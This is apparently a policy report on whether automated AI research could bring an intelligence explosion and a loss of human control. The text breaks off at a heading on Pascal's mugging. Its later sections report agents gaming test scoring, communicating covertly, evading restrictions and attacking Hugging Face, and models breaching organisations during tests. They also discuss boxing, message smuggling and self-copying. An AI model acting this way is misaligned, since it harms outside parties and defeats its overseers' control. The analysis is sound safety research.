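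*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) builds this distinction into its model. Progress in efficiency yields more AI labour from the same chips, while progress in capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The model treats the tasks as complements, so adding a lot of labour to some of them achieves little while others still need a person. It leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process once AI could do every task.

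New algorithms may also need more computing power to deliver their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. If that gap is fundamental to AI, a burst of new ideas on a fixed stock of chips would bring disappointing gains. But the gap could also exist because companies expected to have more chips each year, and so had little reason to search for methods that made better use of a fixed number. An AI that expected no more chips would have a strong reason to search for such methods.

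All these models hold the number of chips constant, but in reality better AI earns money that buys more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues add this loop, progress can accelerate even where software improvements alone would not be enough. The acceleration would be slower, because companies have to raise the money, build data centres and find the electricity for them.

Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to everything else, either. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in tasks with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI could then become far better than people at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a business. But it might also discover how to learn from much less experience, which could quickly extend its gains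 to other kinds of work.

### Data that would narrow the estimates

Most of the uncertainty comes from facts that AI companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues most need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and how each company divides its research budget between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders have struggled to estimate efficiency growth since 2024 because developers say little about how much computing power they use for training, and there are no public data on spending on running AI agents. The researchers also want direct measures of how much AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances, which the companies' own figures on automated work only partly provide.

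Spending figures would help because a cost-minimising company spends on each input in proportion to how much a small percentage increase in that input adds to research. If running AI agents took 2% of the budget, a 1% increase in the agents' effective labour would add about 0.02% to research effort. That share would have to become much larger before better agents could substantially speed up the whole company.

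Separating λ from β requires cases in which research effort and software do not rise together. A company could create such a case by suddenly doubling the AI labour on one line of research while leaving similar lines unchanged. The immediate change in the speed of progress would indicate λ, and the later slowdown, as the easy ideas ran out, would indicate β.

The ideal experiment for measuring the compute bottleneck would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. The cheapest option they propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add nearly as much progress as doubling both, the bottleneck is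 weak. If it would add almost none, an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely.

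## What measurements of automated AI research show

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish some of the figures the economists want, and METR has examined others inside Anthropic. These figures show that AI took over a large share of AI research work during 2026. It is much less clear how far this has sped up progress, because a company can automate most of its work and still have to wait for the parts that aren't automated.

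### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, uses a six-level scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and introduce a solution.

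Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models and internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate the work. Outsiders cannot repeat the ratings because they don't have those records.

The size of the jump depends partly on where the scale sets the boundaries between levels. A task counts as AL3 if it needs close direction and as AL4 once a general instruction is enough. If many tasks were just below that boundary in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all across it by August. The index also doesn't measure how much each piece of work matters, so the 26% could include a quarter of the useful discoveries or hardly any.

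Counts of code are a cruder measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also found that engineers' reviews of one another's code had become a bottleneck.

OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI both set the goal and judged that it had been met. The supporting data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measure how much the agents were used. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the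 research organisation, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. This measure counts all running time, including any spent on dead ends. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed attempts, so the share of all such tasks that agents completed alone is lower than the share of successful ones. For example, if 70% of attempts succeeded and 55% of those successes involved intervention, agents would complete about 32% of the tasks alone.

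By contrast, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He and OpenAI could both be right if the improvement OpenAI reported came mainly from routine requests. OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure, which saves time without requiring new ideas.

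### Tasks with a score and questions without one

AI does best when someone else has defined success. Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

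The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient that code is, and Anthropic warns against treating the speed-up as a gain in real training. Code that a company has used for years has less left to fix. METR's NanoGPT experiment came closer to that situation, and the agents' gains soon dwindled.

Claude has also done well on a less routine problem with a clear score. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how a weak model could best supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed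 every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the work's original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. In the news item *Autonomous AI research is still far away*, Vincent (2026) blames weak creative problem-solving and research judgement for the agents' failure in a study of this kind. That explanation fits the evidence, although two cases are too few to support the headline. The original authors knew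 the questions well, but they may have preferred their own approach.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave Claude only the session up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared that answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April.

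Those percentages make the models look better than they are because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes long before it can replace a good researcher.

### METR's time horizons

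METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how much work an AI system can do on its own. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person twelve hours, however long the model takes.

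Anthropic reports that the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, close to the three months that Chan and colleagues use. Two months later, METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months. In eighteen months, a twelve-hour horizon would grow to about nineteen working weeks if it doubled every three months, but only about seven if it doubled every four.

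The measure has also reached its upper limit. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and regards readings above that as unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says the longest task in the set takes 30 hours and estimates from another index that Mythos might have a horizon of about 40. When a model completes most of the few long tasks available, one or two further successes can add many hours to the estimate. To tell whether the latest models have departed from the earlier trend, METR would need a new set of long tasks and would have to pay people to spend days on each one.

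Todd expected Mythos to have a horizon of only about six hours at an 80% success rate. A company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised would probably care more about that number.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to estimate. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the result robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, with 40 honest successes, 40 failures and 20 attempts that pass only because it exploited a flaw in the scoring program. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is below sixteen hours. If it counts the cheating as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is above sixteen hours. If it leaves those attempts out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is sixteen hours.

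### From a share of the work to a speed

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to people as well as to training runs. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work at a laboratory, and people have to do the other 20% at their usual pace. A project that used to take 100 days would still take 20 even if AI did its part instantly, so research would go at most five times as fast.

| How much faster AI makes 80% of the work | Days for a 100-day project | Overall speed |
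|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 12 times | 27 | 3.75 times |
| Instant | 20 | 5 times |

Anthropic calls this rule by its name in computing, Amdahl's law, and gives its queue of code awaiting human review as an example. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the work in August. If that work had taken no time and the other 74% had gone at its old pace, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the index measures shares of working time, which it may not. Any larger gain must come partly from work that people still direct closely, which fits METR's finding that researchers mostly use the models as assistants.

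The rule also implies that automating the last few tasks matters most. Reducing the human share from 20% to 10% raises the maximum speed from 5 times to 10, while reducing it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 times to 100. Progress could therefore look unremarkable for years while automation advanced, then speed up sharply as AI took over the last few tasks. That depends on whether human decisions or experiments take up the remaining time, since better AI can replace a slow decision but still has to wait for a training run to finish.

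### Whether progress has sped up

In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By October, users of the company's best internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

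People also tend to misjudge how AI affects their speed. In May 2026 METR cited research in which participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers of its models. METR reviewed the report, found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

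Controlled experiments can err in the opposite direction. METR's study of software developers compares tasks done with and without AI, but 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed work on which AI would have helped most, and METR concluded in February 2026 that its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low.

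Another approach measures how quickly the models improve, rather than how people work. No single test can do this for long, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests, estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. The method makes no assumption about how fast capability should grow, and the researchers found that it could detect sudden accelerations.

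Epoch's index has not shown an obvious acceleration during 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch put the average rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score began climbing about 90% faster in April 2024, but Anthropic did not release its coding agent until ten months later, so things other than coding agents can also cause an acceleration.

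METR's November assessment, the most thorough measurement so far, reached a different result because it could include models that the public had not seen. Its staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen people and studying Anthropic's data on test results, computing, staff and AI use. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

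METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR based the estimate mostly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

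That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. If growth were normally 25% faster than in that period, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

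The result also depends on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the three internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to about 1.9. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but the increase is in the direction that people expecting a take-off would have predicted.

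METR is confident that the extra speed does not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's own finding. In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A figure of 1.8 would fit both statements. In a public report in August, Anthropic had also said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,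 2026) describes the private version of that report as less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

The public therefore read "less than two" when "about two" would have been more informative. The difference can matter for a company's safety commitments. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

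METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress within the next twelve months. It has no confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Readers cannot judge this for themselves, because Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. That is a real drawback of publishing the details, but Anthropic could still show the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

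### Signs for and against a take-off

More code, more agents and more hours of agent work are poor warning signs of rapid take-off, because all three could rise tenfold at a company while the wait for experimental results still limited its progress. The observations in the table would better distinguish that company from one whose progress was accelerating.

| Measure | Reading in 2026 | For a coming take-off | Against it |
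|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | About 16 points a year | A much faster rise for a year or more, without faster growth in computing power | A steady rise even after AI leads most research |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate, by METR's estimate | A multiple that keeps growing with each new model | A return to the earlier rate after one jump |
| Human help with agents' tasks at OpenAI | In over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Little help even on tasks of several weeks | As much help as before, on the same kinds of task |
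| Open-ended research | Original authors rejected both results in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Acceptance by expert reviewers who do not know that AI did the work | Continued rejection despite faultless engineering |
| Choice of the next step when a person has chosen well | Anthropic's judge prefers the model about 20% of the time | A majority, with independent judges | No improvement as models get better at coding |
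| Gains from running agents for longer | Nearly gone after a few thousand dollars in METR's NanoGPT test | Gains that last longer with each new model | Gains that run out just as early |

The second row of the table comes closest to a direct test for an intelligence explosion. A company that stays at twice its earlier speed has accelerated only once. If METR repeated its assessment and found three times the earlier rate, and then five times, while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence that each improvement was speeding up the next. If the rate stayed near twice the earlier one while Claude's share of the work rose from 26% to 60%, that would be good evidence for Thorstad's bottlenecks.

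Tests of how well AI does open-ended research and chooses the next step could give earlier warning, because they measure abilities for which research still needs people. If AI began to match good researchers at choosing what to try, the human share of the work could shrink quickly and limit overall speed less.

A government that relied on public products for any of these measurements would get them late, because OpenAI and Anthropic use their best models internally before they sell them. The part of METR's estimate that most worried its readers came from Anthropic models that were not for sale.

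## Whether faster AI research would put machines beyond human control

Faster AI research, even a rapid take-off, would lead to a dangerous loss of control only if the resulting systems gained great power over the world outside the laboratory and nobody could direct how they used it. If a very powerful system obeyed its owner, the danger would come from what the owner did with it. Someone could turn off a disobedient system that had little power, though it could do some damage first.

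### How a research lead could become power

The standard account of how an AI or its developer could gain that much power is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Whether the first developer gets one depends on how its lead compares with the length of the take-off. A project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom therefore expected a take-off lasting days or weeks to produce a single winner, and one lasting many years to leave several competitors. However, a large lead does not guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take control of the world.

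Software also has advantages that institutions lack. A system that works ten times as fast as a person can do ten weeks of that person's planning in one week. A company can copy a trained model onto every suitable chip it owns, while a ministry needs years to recruit and train a few thousand staff. The copies can share results at once, without the rivalries that slow large organisations. However, they have the same blind spots, so one flaw could affect them all.

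In a blog post replying to common objections, Häggström (2015) compares the situation to people's control over tigers, which comes from intelligence, not strength. The comparison leaves out the need for tools, without which a clever person alone with a tiger is in serious trouble. People control tigers because generations of shared knowledge have given them fences, rifles and organisations. An AI would start with the written part of that knowledge but would still have to get hold of the tools.

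A machine might not need to match people at everything before it could seize power. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, asks which abilities would be enough, and suggests that language matters a great deal because people exert much of their influence through words. He also describes a program that became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. The program apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner is stuck, which every human player soon notices. This example proves little about world politics, but it is a reason not to be reassured when AI gets simple things wrong.

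### Where ability has to wait

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a guide to it that September, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference that a more capable AI system will necessarily be more powerful. They define capability as what a system can do and power as its ability to change the world around it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their expectation that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that people will spend more of their working lives directing AI.

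They divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion can take decades. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

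Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not remove these delays, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. A system would still have to wait for factories, experiments and changes in the law, however often it redesigned itself. They therefore expect its effects to be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly.

This is a good argument about how soon AI will transform the economy, but it is less reassuring about danger, because many of the delays occur only when people have to consent. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system until trials are complete, but it can't choose whether someone attacks its computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow, especially where safety is critical, but still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

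How much protection the outside world provides depends on the action. The delays in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Action | What it has to wait for | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Building chip factories or power stations | Machinery, construction and permits | Years |
| Developing a medicine | Trials that follow patients over time | Years |
| Training a large new model | Chips to finish the calculation | Months |
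| Getting people to do physical work | Someone who accepts the money or the order | Hours to weeks |
| Persuading people | Their attention and trust | Minutes to months |
| Breaking into connected computers | Little, if a weakness already exists | Minutes to days |

Cyber operations avoid most of the physical delays because the machines and connections are already in place. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Defenders can use AI too, but finding a weakness takes less time than installing a fix on every affected machine without breaking anything.

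The evidence on persuasion is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also noted that the AI election manipulation many people had expected had not happened. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This counts against the prediction but does not refute it, since people who give to charity are not necessarily acting against their interests.

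Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about forecasting events such as elections. They argue that extra computing helps much less with forecasting than with chess, and that teams of people can use AI too. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. If he is right, an AI could plan better than the governments trying to restrain it, though it would still act in a world that nobody can predict well.

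Hacking and persuasion would not be enough for an AI to keep control of the world, because data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply. Until robots could do this work, an AI that got rid of those people would soon lose the machines it runs on, so it would have to pay, deceive or threaten people to keep them working. These physical limits are a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over the world in days. They provide much less protection against severe damage, or against a system that becomes hard to remove because people have come to depend on it.

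### Paperclips and the goals of machines

A powerful AI could still be safe if it pursued goals that people had chosen well. Häggström used a thought experiment of Bostrom's to explain why this might fail, in his chapter of the Parliament's 2018 collection by Bentley and colleagues. Programmers give an AI that runs a paperclip factory the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. They keep improving it and one day, more or less by accident, set off rapid self-improvement. The AI becomes superintelligent, keeps its goal and turns the whole planet, people included, into paperclips. Häggström stressed that nobody fears this literally. The example is meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to disaster without any malice.

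The story relies on two claims. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. The exceptions are contrived, such as the goal of remaining less intelligent than a dog. Häggström defines intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever the goal is. Making endless paperclips seems stupid to people because it conflicts with what they want, but a machine could pursue that goal very cleverly.

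The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones. Häggström lists staying switched on, acquiring hardware and other resources, improving their own software and hardware, and keeping their final goal. He adds that a machine whose final goal conflicts with human values would hide the conflict until it could overcome any resistance. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, can't make any while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It would also have a reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, as a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016) points out, because their atoms could become paperclips.

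The AI's reason for keeping its goal is less obvious. Suppose it considers switching from making paperclips to protecting ecosystems. It would judge the change by its current goal, and switching would almost certainly lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps that goal. For the same reason, it would resist programmers who tried to correct its goal later.

Some critics expect a superintelligent machine to realise that such a goal is worthless. Häggström replied to one of them, the blogger Brett Hall, in 2016 that this would require an objectively true morality that gives high priority to human welfare. A sufficiently intelligent machine would also have to be able to discover that morality and then act on it. All of this could be true, but a government that relied on it would be taking a large risk, because these philosophical questions are unsettled.

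### Pinker's objection

At the 2017 workshop, Pinker objected that disaster scenarios give AI a typically male psychology, when an AI could just as well have more female characteristics, such as compassion. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he attributes the drive to dominate to natural selection in one species of primate and calls it "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems". Bentley argued similarly in the Parliament's collection that people have bred cats and dogs to suit their needs, and that pets do not plot to kill their owners.

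Pinker is right that intelligence does not bring a lust for power, but Häggström's argument does not depend on one. When the science writer Michael Shermer claimed that wiping out humanity would require aggression, Häggström answered that a heat-seeking missile steers towards its target without feeling any. Similarly, a machine could acquire resources because they helped with its task.

Pinker also told the workshop that a machine with the goal of survival might destroy people to survive, and that the solution was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström had explained minutes earlier that survival could become an intermediate goal even if no programmer had specified it. In 2019, Pinker added that nobody would ever implement a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. That is very probably true, but it reduces the danger only if developers can specify all the other goals the machine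 should have, and Häggström thinks small mistakes in doing so could be catastrophic.

His reply to Pinker also has a weakness, because power, though useful for almost any goal, may not be worth seizing. Suppose a system can either achieve a share *c* of its goal by cooperating with people or try to take over, with a probability *p* of achieving the whole goal and otherwise none of it. Trying to take over makes sense only if *p* is greater than *c*. A system that can achieve 95% of its goal through cooperation would need a better than 95% chance of success, while one that expects to achieve only 5% because people will soon shut it down would need little more than a 5% chance.

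Instrumental convergence is therefore most worrying for a system that has an open-ended goal, plans far ahead, disagrees strongly with people and has a good chance of winning a conflict with them. A machine that has to make a hundred paperclips by Friday would gain almost nothing from seizing the rest of the planet's resources. It might still gain from extra computing time or from getting round a restriction, which carry much less risk than a takeover. If Häggström is right, such small violations should appear long before any attempt to seize power.

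The theory also assumes that the machine has a stable final goal. In the paperclip story, programmers give the factory's AI its goal directly. Today's developers instead train language models by rewarding certain behaviour, and nobody can reliably tell what goals, if any, a model has acquired. A model may have no single goal to maximise, and the paperclip story would then describe it poorly. But developers can't simply follow Pinker's advice to avoid bad goals if they can't tell what goals a model has.

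### Control without shared goals

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI even if its goals are wrong. In their guide, they claim that doing so does not seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. Companies already restrict what software can access, monitor what it does and keep the ability to shut it down, and they could do the same with AI.

Häggström is much less confident. His chapter discusses keeping a superintelligent AI "in a box", where it can affect the world only through a narrow channel that people supervise. He reports that researchers tend to expect this to work for a short time at best. In another paper, he examines an extreme version in which the AI may only answer yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer. He finds that even this AI might in principle smuggle out a dangerous message, though it is unclear whether it could in practice.

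A company would have little use for such a restricted system in its research. An AI that does research has to write and run code, use many chips and read large amounts of information, and each of these permissions gives it more ways to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that control is possible with known methods, but it is harder to keep using those methods when they slow a company's research and its competitors are moving faster.

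*Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, takes an intermediate position. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to prevent an unfriendly superintelligence, but argues that it is rational to expect a solution, as with many other unsolved technical problems. It concludes that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on the time available. In 2017, Häggström warned that researchers might need decades to solve the problem. If take-off lasted one year, they would have to find, test and apply a solution within months, probably with help from the systems whose goals were in doubt.

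### What agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on this dispute from real systems. The largest was the attack on Hugging Face. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found ways to communicate, built on one another's discoveries and got round some of their restrictions. About 1,200 agents communicated this way. METR investigated in August and found that they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

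Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. In July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack is a small example of what Häggström's theory predicts. Knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any task in it, and the agents looked for that information where they had no permission to go. As Fortunato stresses, the agents need not have had hostile intentions. They responded to a gap between what their designers wanted and what the test rewarded. But the incident is little evidence that AI systems have long-term goals, since the agents were working on a short assignment.

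Lasting loss of control would require much more, because the system would have to keep running where its developer could not reach it, obtain computing power, and withstand attempts to remove it. In July, the agents depended on OpenAI, which could stop them. No public account of the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents describes a model that kept running out of its developer's reach.

One way a model could escape human control is by copying itself to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models were getting better at the separate tasks this would involve, but doubted that they could manage the whole process under real conditions. If copying took six independent steps, a model that completed each step 80% of the time would complete all six only 26% of the time. Raising the success rate for each step to 95% would raise the overall rate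 to 74%. Steady improvement on the separate tasks could therefore turn a mostly unsuccessful system into a mostly successful one quite suddenly. Under real conditions, however, defenders could also notice the attempt and interrupt it.

Being able to stop an agent also helps little until someone knows it has to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had been able to copy themselves elsewhere, a week would have been plenty of time to do it.

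People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook can reasonably see these incidents as failures of ordinary security. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented them, and they were stopped without anyone solving the problem of machine goals. But the incidents are hard to reconcile with the pair's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it, because these agents attacked outside organisations during tests. People who expect a rapid take-off see the same events as an early warning, because the agents broke their limits for ordinary reasons and later agents will be more capable. Both interpretations are consistent with what happened. Companies had not applied the available controls well enough, and the incidents leave open whether those controls would hold against a much stronger system.

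Fortunato thinks people are more likely to lose control gradually than in a single event. After agents succeed at narrow tasks, companies give them more tools, then let them run longer with less supervision. Each decision can be sensible on its own, yet people may end up with formal authority over work they no longer effectively control. To detect this, a regulator would have to find out how much of the agents' work people actually checked and whether the company could keep operating if it turned the agents off.

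## How to weigh an unlikely but extreme outcome

A legislator who thinks people will probably keep control of AI still has to decide how much to spend guarding against the chance that they won't. Economists usually start with expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Most of the dispute is about whether to trust this calculation when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous.

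### A sum for the European Union

Suppose a runaway AI could kill everyone in the EU, which has about 450 million residents. When European governments decide whether to make a road safer, they typically value preventing one death at a few million euros. At €3 million per death, the loss would come to about €1.35 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). A measure that cut the probability of that loss by one in a million would be worth about €1.35 billion.

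Economists derive figures like the €3 million from what people will give up to avoid small risks, so it is not the price of a person. If a million people would each pay €3 to escape a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay €3 million to prevent, on average, one death. The €1.35 billion amounts to €3 from each resident, which is quite believable. The €1.35 quadrillion is much less believable, because it equals about 75 years of the EU's economic output. The method works best for small changes in risk.

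The measure's value depends almost entirely on how much it is assumed to reduce the risk. A reduction of one in a thousand would be worth €1.35 trillion, while one in a billion would be worth €1.35 million, about the yearly cost of ten officials. Nobody can test which figure is right, because that would require comparing many worlds with the measure to many without it.

The calculation counts only people alive today, so it avoids AlgorithmWatch's objection to reasoning from trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by the standard cost-benefit analysis they already use. They object to the argument from future generations because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people living now, which a democratic government could not impose.

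Häggström does a similar calculation for the whole world. If a new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He takes this figure seriously but does not conclude that taking such a risk is always wrong. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to absurd decisions, and philosophers have not agreed on how to prevent this.

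### Pascal's mugging

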